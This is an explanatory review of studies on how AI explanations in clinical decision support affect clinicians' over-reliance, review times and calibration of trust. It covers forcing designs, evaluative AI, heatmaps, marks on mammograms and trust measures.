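Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained each one in terms of its flavour and the carbohydrates saved, but it picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately.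 Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
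| Right across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice, and did not differ significantly from one another. But accuracy across all meals barely changed, which implies that people did worse with forcing when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from the table, their accuracy on those meals was about 67% with forcing, compared with 72% without it. If the same effects held for an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy by nearly 4 points.

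Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the dislike was mild. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave them lower scores for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences were not significant. The pattern was clearer in the correlations, where higher trust in the system and a stronger wish to use it went with worse performance when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose an interface by asking staff which one they liked could therefore pick the one that reduces over-reliance least.

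The benefit was also uneven. With forcing, the share of people who found the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

Evidence from clinical decisions is less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people less inclined to effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. Physicians who have to dismiss the same prompt many times a day may stop reading it.

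Withholding part of an explanation can also backfire when the full explanation is easy to check. The two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* gave people suggested solutions to route-finding and proofreading problems, with a full explanation, a partial one meant to make them think, or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can follow a marked route to see whether it is the shortest, so hiding half of it removes a useful check.

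### Explanations on request or only on disagreement

A less intrusive design, which many clinicians say they want, shows an explanation only when the clinician asks for one. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia about a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Half asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional. The researchers conclude that senior clinicians would look at explanations mainly when the output differed from what they expected, and that explanations would matter less once staff knew from experience how reliable the alerts were.

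Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, heard something similar from 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina. The researchers showed them a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus under control. One participant said they would open the explanation to see why the system rated a patient as high risk when their own estimate was lower, but probably wouldn't bother if the two estimates matched.

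Some of the HIV staff wanted explanations for a different purpose, to help them decide what to do about a patient's risk. If homelessness accounted for much of that risk, one of them said, social workers could try to find the patient housing. Explanations could serve this purpose even when a clinician fully accepts the risk score. The eight Dutch clinicians in interviews reanalysed by Mingels and Penders (2026) likewise wanted guidance they could act on more than technical transparency.

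In these interviews, clinicians described what they expect to do, which may differ from what they do on a busy ward. The HIV prototype was a static mock-up with no model behind it. Rahman and colleagues used only cases where the prediction was correct, so participants never had to use an explanation to catch a wrong alert.

An interface could follow these preferences automatically by showing an explanation only when the clinician and the AI disagree. It would need to record the clinician's judgement before showing the AI's advice, because seeing the advice first may sway the clinician towards it. This rule would save reading time, but the results from the students in Khanna and colleagues' study suggest that it would not make explanations safer. Nearly all of the benefit and harm came from cases in which only the student or only the AI was right, and the rule would still show explanations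 in all of those.

Explanations on request have a further weakness, because clinicians must first suspect that something is wrong. A physician who makes the same mistake as the AI has no reason to click. Khanna and colleagues propose a confidence threshold instead, which spares clinicians from deciding whether to ask for an explanation. But this depends on the model's confidence being informative, and it hardly was in their experiment.

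### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects that forcing designs still recommend one answer and then justify it, and that a pause only delays the recommendation. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the clinician chooses which diagnoses to consider and the system presents the evidence for and against each. The system may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend a diagnosis.

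Miller illustrates this with a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions. The system highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. When the clinician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis. It lists the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The clinician can then view the same kind of list for melanoma.

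He argues that this fits how experts think. They usually form a hunch quickly and then test it, so a tool that suppresses hunches wastes their experience. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

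One way to calculate such evidence is the "weight of evidence", which compares how common a finding is with and without the diagnosis:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the diagnosis is right / probability of the finding if it is wrong)

Suppose bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of other lesions. The ratio is 3, so its logarithm, the finding's weight, is positive and bleeding supports the diagnosis. If itching occurs in 10% of basal cell carcinomas and 40% of other lesions, the ratio is 1/4 and the weight is negative. If the two findings are independent, their weights add, which is the same as multiplying the ratios. The product is 3/4, so together the findings count slightly against the diagnosis. A clinician can see both weights, which a single score would hide.

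In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a system of this kind in behavioural experiments. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone, and they relied on the AI less. They also ignored good advice slightly more often than people who received a recommendation, as one would expect when the display doesn't state the answer.

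In the nearest test on physicians, by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted wrong advice far more often from GPT-4's differential lists than from the other formats. Like Miller's design, those lists set out several diagnoses side by side, but they put the most likely one first and so still contained a recommendation, which his design would avoid. With his design too, if the system leaves out the correct diagnosis, as GPT-4's list did for the woman with the painful eye, the clinician may not think to ask about it.

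A case study, *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2025), shows how the idea might work in a clinic. The researchers followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The team first tried standard explanation methods, but these did not satisfy the clinicians. A simple graph of the prediction worked better because clinicians could use it to examine the prediction and compare it with their own assessment. The study covered only three clinicians and nine infants, and the team could show each prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further care. It can therefore show why clinicians came to trust the system, but not whether the graph would have improved their decisions.

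Miller acknowledges that evaluative AI will probably demand more mental effort than a recommendation does, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. He recommends evaluative AI for decisions that are fairly infrequent, have serious consequences and leave time to explore the options.

### How intensive care clinicians used sepsis advice

Clinicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often have to choose between fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians make this choice for four patients while thinking aloud. The clinicians had no AI for the first patient, saw only a recommendation for the second, and for the third also saw the five measurements that had most influenced how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they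 saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients.

The type of display made little difference to the clinicians' treatment decisions. They chose the same treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions whichever version they saw, compared with 33% when they didn't see its advice. With 24 decisions per display, that is a difference of two decisions.

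Clinicians rated the AI as more useful when it showed the list of measurements than when it gave only a recommendation, and reported that it did more for their confidence. They also rated cases about one point harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the treatment chart than when they had no AI. One clinician described spending extra mental energy working out why the model had used a kidney blood test but apparently not a measure of pressure in the veins. However, every clinician saw the displays in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have contributed to these differences.

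The think-aloud recordings show differences in how clinicians used the AI that an agreement rate misses. Seven clinicians ignored the AI, two always accepted at least part of its advice, and three accepted either all of it or none. The other 12 "negotiated", for instance by accepting the fluids but not the vasopressor, or by postponing one of the two. One of them had planned to restart vasopressors, saw on the chart that few colleagues would have done so, and gave fluids instead. Another went against the AI because the explanation gave no good reason for preferring fluids. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures such as trust and reliance overlook ways clinicians use AI successfully.

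We don't know whether negotiation succeeded here, because the researchers had no correct answers to score against and had deliberately chosen situations in which the model's advice differed from common practice. Many clinicians also wanted to check the advice away from the screen. Eleven mentioned gathering more information at the bedside, for example by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds. A display could suggest such tests but can't replace them.

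### Links to the patient's data

An interface can give quick access to evidence already in the patient's record. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied AICare, a system that plots a patient's predicted risk over successive visits. Pointing at a visit brings up the test results from that day, and clicking on a risk factor adds its history to the graph. A language model also writes a short summary.

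Such links can help clinicians spot errors with little effort. One chief physician objected that the written summary had flagged digestive disease even though the recorded value was zero. Without the value on the screen, she would have had to search the record to find the mistake, or might have believed the summary.

Sixteen clinicians, including nurses and students, estimated either dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year or the risk of premature birth. Each judged five patients with AICare and five from a static record. Screen recordings from 12 of the clinicians showed how they used AICare.

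| | Senior (9 people) | Junior (3 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case without AI | 114 seconds | 111 seconds |
| Time per case with AICare | 132 seconds | 75 seconds |
| Average count of pointing at the risk curve | 2.13 | 0.60 |
| Average count of switching between past and current data | 1.69 | 0.40 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that senior clinicians used the links to challenge the model, while juniors used its summary to structure their own analysis. The differences in clicking and pointing were statistically significant, but the changes in time were not. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years of experience, but its figures imply that all three juniors came from one hospital, where only one participant had that little experience. The other two may have been experienced nurses, in which case the differences between the groups could reflect profession as much as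 seniority.

It is also unclear whether more checking led to better decisions. The researchers compared accuracy for eight clinicians at the same hospital. The five seniors got 20 of 25 cases right with AICare and 14 without it, while the three juniors got 9 of 15 right with it and 11 without it. Neither difference was significant. Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale and perceived workload fell. The study compared AICare with no AI at all, so it is unclear how much the links contributed to these changes, if at all.

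### What the designs cost

The table sets the extra work that each design demands against the people who have tried it.

| Design | Extra work for the clinician | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | About a minute per case in the trial | 70 physicians in a randomised trial |
| Forced wait | 30 seconds per case in the experiment | Lay users |
| Explanation on request | A click, and noticing the need for it | Lay users; clinicians gave opinions in interviews |
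| Explanation only on disagreement | A recorded first judgement | Clinicians gave opinions in interviews |
| Links to patient data | About 18 seconds per case for senior staff | 16 clinicians, compared with no AI |
| Evidence for and against | More reading and thinking | Participants in behavioural experiments; three clinicians in a case study |

The first figure may be too low. Six physicians in the human-first group of Everett and colleagues' trial did not always follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. When the researchers excluded these six, the human-first average rose to 723 seconds, 92 more than in the AI-first group, and the difference became significant. They made this comparison after the trial and removed people from only one group, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

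An extra minute is a modest delay in a difficult diagnosis that already takes ten, but similar delays add up in faster work. A radiologist reading 60 X-rays with a 30-second wait on each would spend half an hour waiting, mostly on images where the AI was right. Recording a judgement first might add much less time, because the radiologist already has to read the image and reach a conclusion, and the only extra step is entering it before the advice appears.

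## Whether explanations lengthen or shorten review time

An explanation can lengthen or shorten a review, because it gives the clinician more to look at but may help them finish the rest sooner. Its effect on review time is therefore harder to predict than that of a forced 30-second wait, which adds 30 seconds to every case.

### Where the time goes

Clinicians reviewing a case with AI advice spend time reading the case, reading the explanation, and resolving any disagreement between the advice and their own view. The explanation takes time to read, but it can shorten or lengthen the other two steps.

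A heatmap can either shorten or lengthen a review. Suppose the physician with the coughing patient takes 40 seconds to read the X-ray and already suspects pneumonia. Reading the heatmap takes 5 seconds, but the red patch over the upper lobe may let the physician stop searching 15 seconds early, which cuts the total to 30 seconds. Now suppose the physician thinks the shadow is an old scar. With only a diagnosis on the screen, they might spend 10 seconds dismissing the diagnosis, for a total of 50 seconds. With the heatmap, they might instead spend 40 seconds looking at the upper lobe again and opening last year's X-ray. Including the 5 seconds to read the heatmap, the total is 85 seconds, 35 more than with the diagnosis alone.

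The time to read an explanation depends heavily on its format. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the step-by-step rationales averaged 189 words and the standard output averaged 63. At a typical adult reading speed of 240 words a minute, they would take about 47 and 16 seconds to read. The extra half-minute adds little to a difficult diagnosis that takes ten minutes, but it would double the time for an X-ray that a radiologist reads in 30 seconds.

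Clinicians can also skip an explanation. In the mammography experiments in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, radiologists rarely opened the numerical explanations. They often looked at the heatmap, often before looking at the AI's suggestion. A radiologist who opens the heatmap first is using it to read the case, so time spent on the heatmap partly replaces time spent searching the image.

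Eye tracking can measure the time readers take to find an abnormality separately from the time they spend examining it. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The main analysis covered X-rays where the box correctly marked a nodule. With boxes, the radiologists' eyes reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner but spent 1.3 seconds longer on it. The radiologists also looked at more of the lungs, and their total reading time rose by 4.9 seconds. Practice may explain some of this increase, because every radiologist read the images with boxes first and could have been faster the second time anyway.

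In daily work, AI seems to save time mainly when there is little to check. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists for four months at a hospital that switched the automatic display of AI results on or off by month. They read normal chest X-rays faster with AI, but their times for abnormal ones did not change significantly. Reading times also rose with the AI's abnormality score. The researchers suggest that a reassuring result lets radiologists finish a normal X-ray with more confidence, while they have to assess and describe a marked lesion. The study measured the effect of AI results as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any explanation.

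### Faster agreement and slower disagreement

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, timed 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals as they decided whether to admit or discharge imaginary cancer patients with COVID-19. The participants used CORONET, a tool that scores the likely severity of the illness from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1. For the first five patients, they saw only the recommendation and the score on a colour bar.

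For the next five, they also saw two explanatory charts. One was a SHAP chart of the patient's features. The other placed the patient among everyone in the model's training data and showed their outcomes, including some that the model had predicted incorrectly.

| Clinician's decision | Median time without explanation | Median time with explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 48 seconds | 38 seconds | −10 seconds (p = 0.042) |
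| Against the recommendation | 61 seconds | 84 seconds | +23 seconds (p = 0.17) |

Clinicians who followed the tool were faster with an explanation, and those who went against it were slower, although chance could explain the slower times. If we treat these medians as typical times, the explanation saves time overall when the 10 seconds saved on each agreement outweigh the 23 seconds lost on each disagreement. If *a* is the share of cases in which the clinician agrees with the tool, the two are equal when:

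10 × *a* = 23 × (1 − *a*)

This gives *a* = 23/33, or about 70%. In 100 cases with 80 agreements, the explanation would save 800 seconds and add 460, shortening review by 3.4 seconds per case on average. With 60 agreements, it would save 600 seconds and add 920, lengthening review by 3.2 seconds per case.

The 70% figure is only a rough guide, partly because the time that disagreement adds is so uncertain. If disagreement added 40 seconds, clinicians would have to agree in 80% of cases to break even. If it added no time, the explanation would save time at any rate of agreement.

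Medians also can't be used to calculate total review time, as averages can, so a department planning a day's work needs the average. Suppose three decisions take 40, 48 and 60 seconds without an explanation, and 30, 38 and 120 seconds with one. The median falls from 48 to 38 seconds, but the average rises from 49 to 63 because one decision takes twice as long.

The study's figures imply that clinicians followed the tool in about 80% of decisions, so the calculation predicts a saving of about 3 seconds per patient. But the total time clinicians spent on patients with explanations did not differ significantly from the time they spent on patients without them (p = 0.846). Thirteen of the 23 clinicians spent less time on the patients with explanations.

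The break-even also holds only if explanations don't change how often clinicians agree with the tool, although changing this is one of their main purposes. If clinicians agreed with a tool in 80% of cases without explanations, they would take an average of 50.6 seconds per case at the median times in the table. If explanations lowered agreement to 70%, the average would be 51.8 seconds, and the saving would disappear. An explanation that helps clinicians catch errors can therefore lengthen review because it leads to more disagreements, which take longer.

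All the clinicians saw the patients in the same order, with the explanations in the second half. By then they knew the layout of the cases, and some may have lost interest. The questionnaire took them 19 minutes on average instead of the expected 30, and nine spent less than six minutes on all ten patients. Practice or boredom could explain why they agreed faster, but neither is likely to have made them slower to disagree, so the rise to 84 seconds, if real, is harder to attribute to the order.

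### Whether fast agreement was over-reliance

Wysocki and colleagues attribute the faster decisions to over-reliance on explanations. They may be right, but CORONET's recommendation was correct for eight of the ten patients, and a good tool should let clinicians accept correct recommendations quickly. Showing over-reliance would require knowing how fast clinicians accepted wrong recommendations, and the study's times combine correct and wrong ones.

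The two patients with wrong recommendations show how an explanation could mislead. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, so it can recommend discharge for someone who needs a hospital bed because of their cancer treatment. One patient had kidney trouble three days after chemotherapy for lymphoma. Without an explanation, 15 of the 23 clinicians followed the tool and discharged him. The other patient had also recently had chemotherapy, and 11 of the 23 discharged her when they were given an explanation.

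The explanation may have helped clinicians notice that the tool had left something out, which is how the researchers interpreted the longer times for disagreement. But the comparison is between two different patients, so the second error may have been easier to spot, and the whole difference amounts to four clinicians. Nearly half of the clinicians still accepted the second error, even though a list of the model's features would have shown that chemotherapy complications were not included.

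### Boxes and similar cases

The chest X-ray experiment in the RSNA article compares review times with two kinds of explanation. Its 220 participants were 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each judged eight X-rays, six with correct AI advice and two with wrong advice. They first examined each X-ray without AI for as long as they liked, and the recorded times exclude this reading. The advice then appeared with either a box around the relevant region or a similar case, and the physician could accept, edit or reject it.

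| AI advice | Display | Correct diagnoses | Average time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 seconds |
| Right | Similar case | 85.3% | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 seconds |
| Wrong | Similar case | 26.1% | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians spent about 4 seconds less on advice that came with a box than on advice that came with a similar case. This is unsurprising, since a similar case is a second X-ray to examine and compare, while a box marks a place on the image the physician has just examined.

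The results for individual X-rays suggest that the time saved depends on whether there is a distinct area to box. When the AI's advice was correct, reviews were faster with boxes for six of the eight X-rays. The exceptions were a normal X-ray, with no abnormality to mark, and one showing pulmonary oedema, fluid that usually spreads through much of both lungs. This could be a coincidence, as there was only one X-ray of each kind.

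Physicians were faster with boxes than with similar cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. They were also more accurate with boxes when the advice was right, but about equally inaccurate with either display when it was wrong. With three correct suggestions for every wrong one, as in the experiment, overall accuracy works out at about 75% with boxes and 70% with similar cases. Because no group saw advice without an explanation, the experiment can't show whether either display saves time compared with a diagnosis alone.

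Physicians also spent less than a second longer on average when the advice was wrong than when it was right, even though they ended with the wrong diagnosis in about three-quarters of the cases with wrong advice. If they had often noticed the errors, they would probably have gone back to the X-ray and taken longer. A hospital that monitored only review times would not have detected the problem.

### What "simple trust" measures

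The researchers' score for "simple trust" is roughly how far a physician's final diagnosis moves toward the advice, divided by the seconds spent considering it. A large positive score means quick agreement, a large negative score means quick rejection, and a score near zero means the physician took a long time to accept or reject the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes than with similar cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. Paul Yi, one of the senior researchers, warned in the RSNA article about relying too much on "whatever the computer tells us".

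Simple trust can rise without any increase in agreement, however, because time is part of the measure. On a simplified version of the scale, a group that agrees with the advice 80% of the time and takes 20 seconds scores 80/20, or 4 points per second. With the same agreement in 16 seconds, it scores 5. The boxes saved about a fifth of the physicians' time, as in this example, so some of the increase in simple trust probably came from a box being quicker to read.

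The researchers also describe simple trust as "reliance without verification", but the physicians had already examined each X-ray before the advice appeared. A physician who had spent a minute on the image and diagnosed pneumonia could accept the same diagnosis from the AI in three seconds, and would get the same high score on this measure as one who had barely looked at the image.

The evidence that boxes increased over-reliance is weak. When the advice was wrong, which is the best test of over-reliance, physicians were right 2.5 percentage points less often when shown boxes than when shown similar cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results support the narrower conclusion that boxes made physicians accept wrong advice faster.

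### Adding more explanation

A display can also slow clinicians down by giving them too much to read. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, tested four levels of detail, each adding to the one before, on 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists. At each level, the clinicians classified ten breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, with advice from a model that was right 81% of the time in tests.

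| What the screen showed | Decision time compared with the diagnosis alone | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | – | 73.6% |
| Added a probability for each diagnosis | 21% longer (not significant) | 74.1% |
| Added the tumour's location | 3% longer (not significant) | 66.3% |
| Added areas of high and low confidence within the location | 55% longer | 66.8% |

Only the most detailed display made decisions significantly slower. If the researchers recorded time in minutes, the typical decision time rose from about 16 seconds to 24. Clinicians found that display harder to understand than the diagnosis alone and agreed with its advice less. Accuracy was significantly lower with both displays that showed the tumour's location, including the most detailed one.

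Every clinician saw the four displays in the same order, from least to most detailed. Practice should have made the later decisions quicker, so the slowdown at the end probably came from the display, unless the clinicians were tired by then. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because tiredness and differences between the image sets could both have contributed to it. If the AI was wrong on one more image in one set of ten than in another, a clinician who always followed its advice would score 10 percentage points lower on that set, which is more than the whole drop.

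Longer decisions did not necessarily feel more demanding. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a second paper on the experiment, reports that clinicians' ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly between the displays. Its discussion says that the most detailed display increased mental demand, but its results show a slightly lower rating for that display than for the diagnosis alone. Clinicians found the display that first included the tumour's location the most stressful, though it was not the one that slowed them most. Stress rose by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale with that display, and the other displays did not raise it significantly.

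The second paper also compares review times by the probability the AI gave for its diagnosis. Clinicians took about 50% longer when this probability was below 90% than when the AI gave none, but their times hardly changed when it was 90% or above. The extra time seems sensible, since a low probability is a reason to look more carefully. But the images that received low probabilities were probably harder for people too, so the clinicians might have slowed down even without seeing the number.

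Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that high AI confidence also made clinicians less accurate by encouraging over-reliance, but the numbers behind this look like a mistake. The paper reports a 1.5-point drop for high confidence as statistically significant (p = 0.020) and an 8.7-point drop for low confidence as not significant (p = 0.675). For both p-values to be right, the margin of error for the low-confidence estimate would have to be about 30 times that for the high-confidence estimate. If the two p-values were swapped, the margins would be almost equal, and the significant result would be that clinicians were less accurate when the AI's confidence was low, which one would expect with harder images.

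### How long different formats take to read

Bergomi and colleagues timed each explanation separately by asking two of their ten clinicians to think aloud. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP chart. They spent 20 to 30 seconds on a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the patient's features and the outcome depend on one another, and more than 30 seconds on the IF-THEN rules, which appeared as a decision tree. A clinician who read all three would spend over a minute per patient on explanations.

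These figures come from only two people, so they show at most which formats tend to be slower. Talking also took time, and comments on one explanation sometimes continued into the next. The clinicians often skipped the Bayesian network because they found it hard to understand, so its average time would probably be longer if they had read it properly.

The decision tree was the slowest format but not the least popular. The emergency physician liked it because it resembled the flowcharts that emergency staff already use. Clinicians who are used to such charts may eventually read them much faster than first-time readers, but a short experiment can't measure that difference.

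The recordings also show that more time doesn't guarantee more scepticism. The emergency physician spent longer on patients' details when the prediction was wrong, perhaps because those cases were harder. Yet each clinician agreed with nine of the ten predictions, and so must have accepted at least four of the five wrong ones.

### Many marks on one mammogram

Simple marks can also lengthen review when an image has several of them. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion of cancer. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

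The difference is 9 seconds, or roughly 2 seconds per mark. The marks show where the AI found something suspicious and how suspicious it was, but not why, so they are not full explanations. Reviews would presumably take longer if each mark came with a reason to read.

The 9 seconds may also overstate how much time the marks add. A mammogram with four suspicious regions is probably more complicated than one with none, and would take longer to read even without AI. To isolate the effect of the marks, researchers would need to compare reading times for the same mammogram with and without them.

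The number of marks depends partly on the threshold the developer chooses. With a lower threshold, the AI should miss fewer cancers, but it also puts more marks on the screen. Readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them, so Taib and colleagues want developers to reduce missed cancers, but without adding more marks. These aims conflict for a given model, and only a better model could fully meet both.

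Interface design can reduce the time readers spend on each mark. *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* tested AI support for breast tomosynthesis, which produces a stack of X-ray slices instead of one flat image. When radiologists had interactive navigation and a flat image made from the slices, AI support cut their average reading time from 39 to 32 seconds. Without these tools, it cut the time only from 42 to 40 seconds. Different radiologists may have contributed to the two comparisons, but the results suggest that AI support saves more time when it helps the reader navigate a large set of images.

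### When a time saving is a gain

A shorter review benefits patients only if the clinician skips unnecessary work. Skipping a second look at a lung saves the same amount of time whether the lung is healthy or has a missed cancer, but it is harmful only in the second case.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI support cut the mean time for double-reading a mammogram from 21 to 13 seconds. Specificity rose by 28%, so readers raised fewer false alarms, but sensitivity fell by 7%, so they also found fewer cancers. At those speeds, reading 1,000 mammograms would take about 2.2 fewer hours. If readers without AI would find cancer in 5 of every 1,000 women, and the 7% is a relative change, readers with AI would miss one of those cancers in about every 2,900 mammograms. The value of this trade-off depends on how many healthy women avoid further tests and how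 readers use the time saved. The study tested AI support as a whole rather than explanations separately, and its mix of cases contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does.

Quick reviews can also be accurate. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers looked at each point for slightly less time when the AI had marked healthy tissue as suspicious. In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Hall (2026) quotes the researchers calling this "a quicker, more superficial review". Yet the readers correctly cleared 39% of these healthy women with AI, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie shows one normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them, although they had also seen the image before.

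Total review time can stay the same while clinicians' attention shifts. In an experiment described in another RSNA article, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women and were more accurate with AI support, with no evidence of a change in reading time. Matsumoto and colleagues, who discuss the same experiment, note that with AI support the radiologists looked longer at the suspicious areas and covered less of the breast. That helps if the AI has marked the right place. If it has missed a cancer elsewhere, the radiologist may spend just as long on the image without looking at the area with the cancer.

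Speed can be a misleading measure of how well a radiologist uses an AI display. In Matsumoto and colleagues' own study, one of the three radiologists took a median of about 5 seconds per X-ray with correctly placed boxes, while the other two took 13 to 15, and was right on 99% of those images. On twelve other X-rays that had a nodule but no box, this radiologist was right on only two, compared with eight when reading them without the AI display. Someone who checked only speed and accuracy on correctly marked images would have rated this radiologist the best user of the tool. The boxes did not cause the speed, since the radiologist's median was about 4 seconds without them.

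If a hospital uses the time it saves to schedule more cases per hour, clinicians will have less time to think about each one. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists make some of their estimates under time pressure. The pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger, and the AI's figure influenced the final estimate more. Scheduling extra cases could therefore make the AI's remaining errors more harmful.

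To find out whether an explanation saves time safely, researchers would have to time the same cases with and without it and report the results separately for right and wrong advice. Few studies do all of this. Wysocki and colleagues compared explained with unexplained advice, but each condition had different patients and only one wrong recommendation. The RSNA experiment separated right from wrong advice but always included an explanation. Rezaeian and colleagues measured time and accuracy at every level of detail, but combined the results for right and wrong advice.

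## Whether explanations calibrate clinicians' trust or only raise it

Calibrated trust is high when an AI's advice is right and low when it is wrong. Average trust doesn't measure this, because a clinician who trusts an AI more after seeing its explanations may be accepting more of its good advice, more of its mistakes, or both.

### Why more trust is not better trust

| | Clinician trusts the advice | Clinician distrusts the advice |
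|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Justified trust: the patient benefits | Too little trust: the clinician loses useful help |
| Advice is wrong | Too much trust: the error may reach the patient | Justified distrust: the clinician looks for another answer |

An explanation that only raises trust makes clinicians more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether or not it is correct. One that calibrates trust makes them more likely to accept correct advice and to reject incorrect advice.

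Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and clinicians trust 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They trust 56 correct diagnoses and 14 wrong ones. Suppose a heatmap raises both rates to 90%, so they trust 72 correct diagnoses and 18 wrong ones, while a text rationale raises trust in correct advice to 90% but lowers trust in wrong advice to 30%, so they trust 72 correct diagnoses and 6 wrong ones. A researcher who measured only average trust would prefer the heatmap, with 90 trusted cases against 78, although clinicians using it trust three times as many wrong diagnoses.

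The heatmap in this example still cuts misjudged cases from 38 to 26, because most of the advice clinicians had distrusted was right.

Trust can also match a system's overall reliability without helping in any particular case. If an AI is right 80% of the time, a physician who puts 80% trust in every diagnosis is well calibrated on average but can't tell which diagnoses to reject.

*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes an attempt to capture the problem in one number, Schmidt and Biessmann's trust coefficient. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one set of answers reveals about another:

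trust coefficient = information shared by the person's decisions and the AI's predictions / information shared by the person's decisions and the right answers

A coefficient above 1 suggests over-reliance, and one below 1 suggests scepticism. Suppose half of a set of X-rays show pneumonia, and the AI is right 80% of the time whether or not pneumonia is present. A physician who copies every AI diagnosis shares 1 bit of information with the AI and about 0.28 bits with the right answers, which gives a coefficient of 3.6. But a physician who is always right scores 0.28, which would count as scepticism. The coefficient can reveal blind copying, but it doesn't replace separate figures for how often physicians follow right and wrong advice.

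### Ten clinicians estimating the age of a pregnancy

Nicolson and colleagues expected explanations to raise trust, and higher trust to increase reliance and improve performance. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each estimated the gestational age of 65 pregnancies from ultrasound images of the fetal head, in three rounds at least a day apart. They saw only the image in the first round, the model's estimate as well in the second, and an explanation too in the third. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of the participants had trained to judge age by eye.

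| | Image only | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
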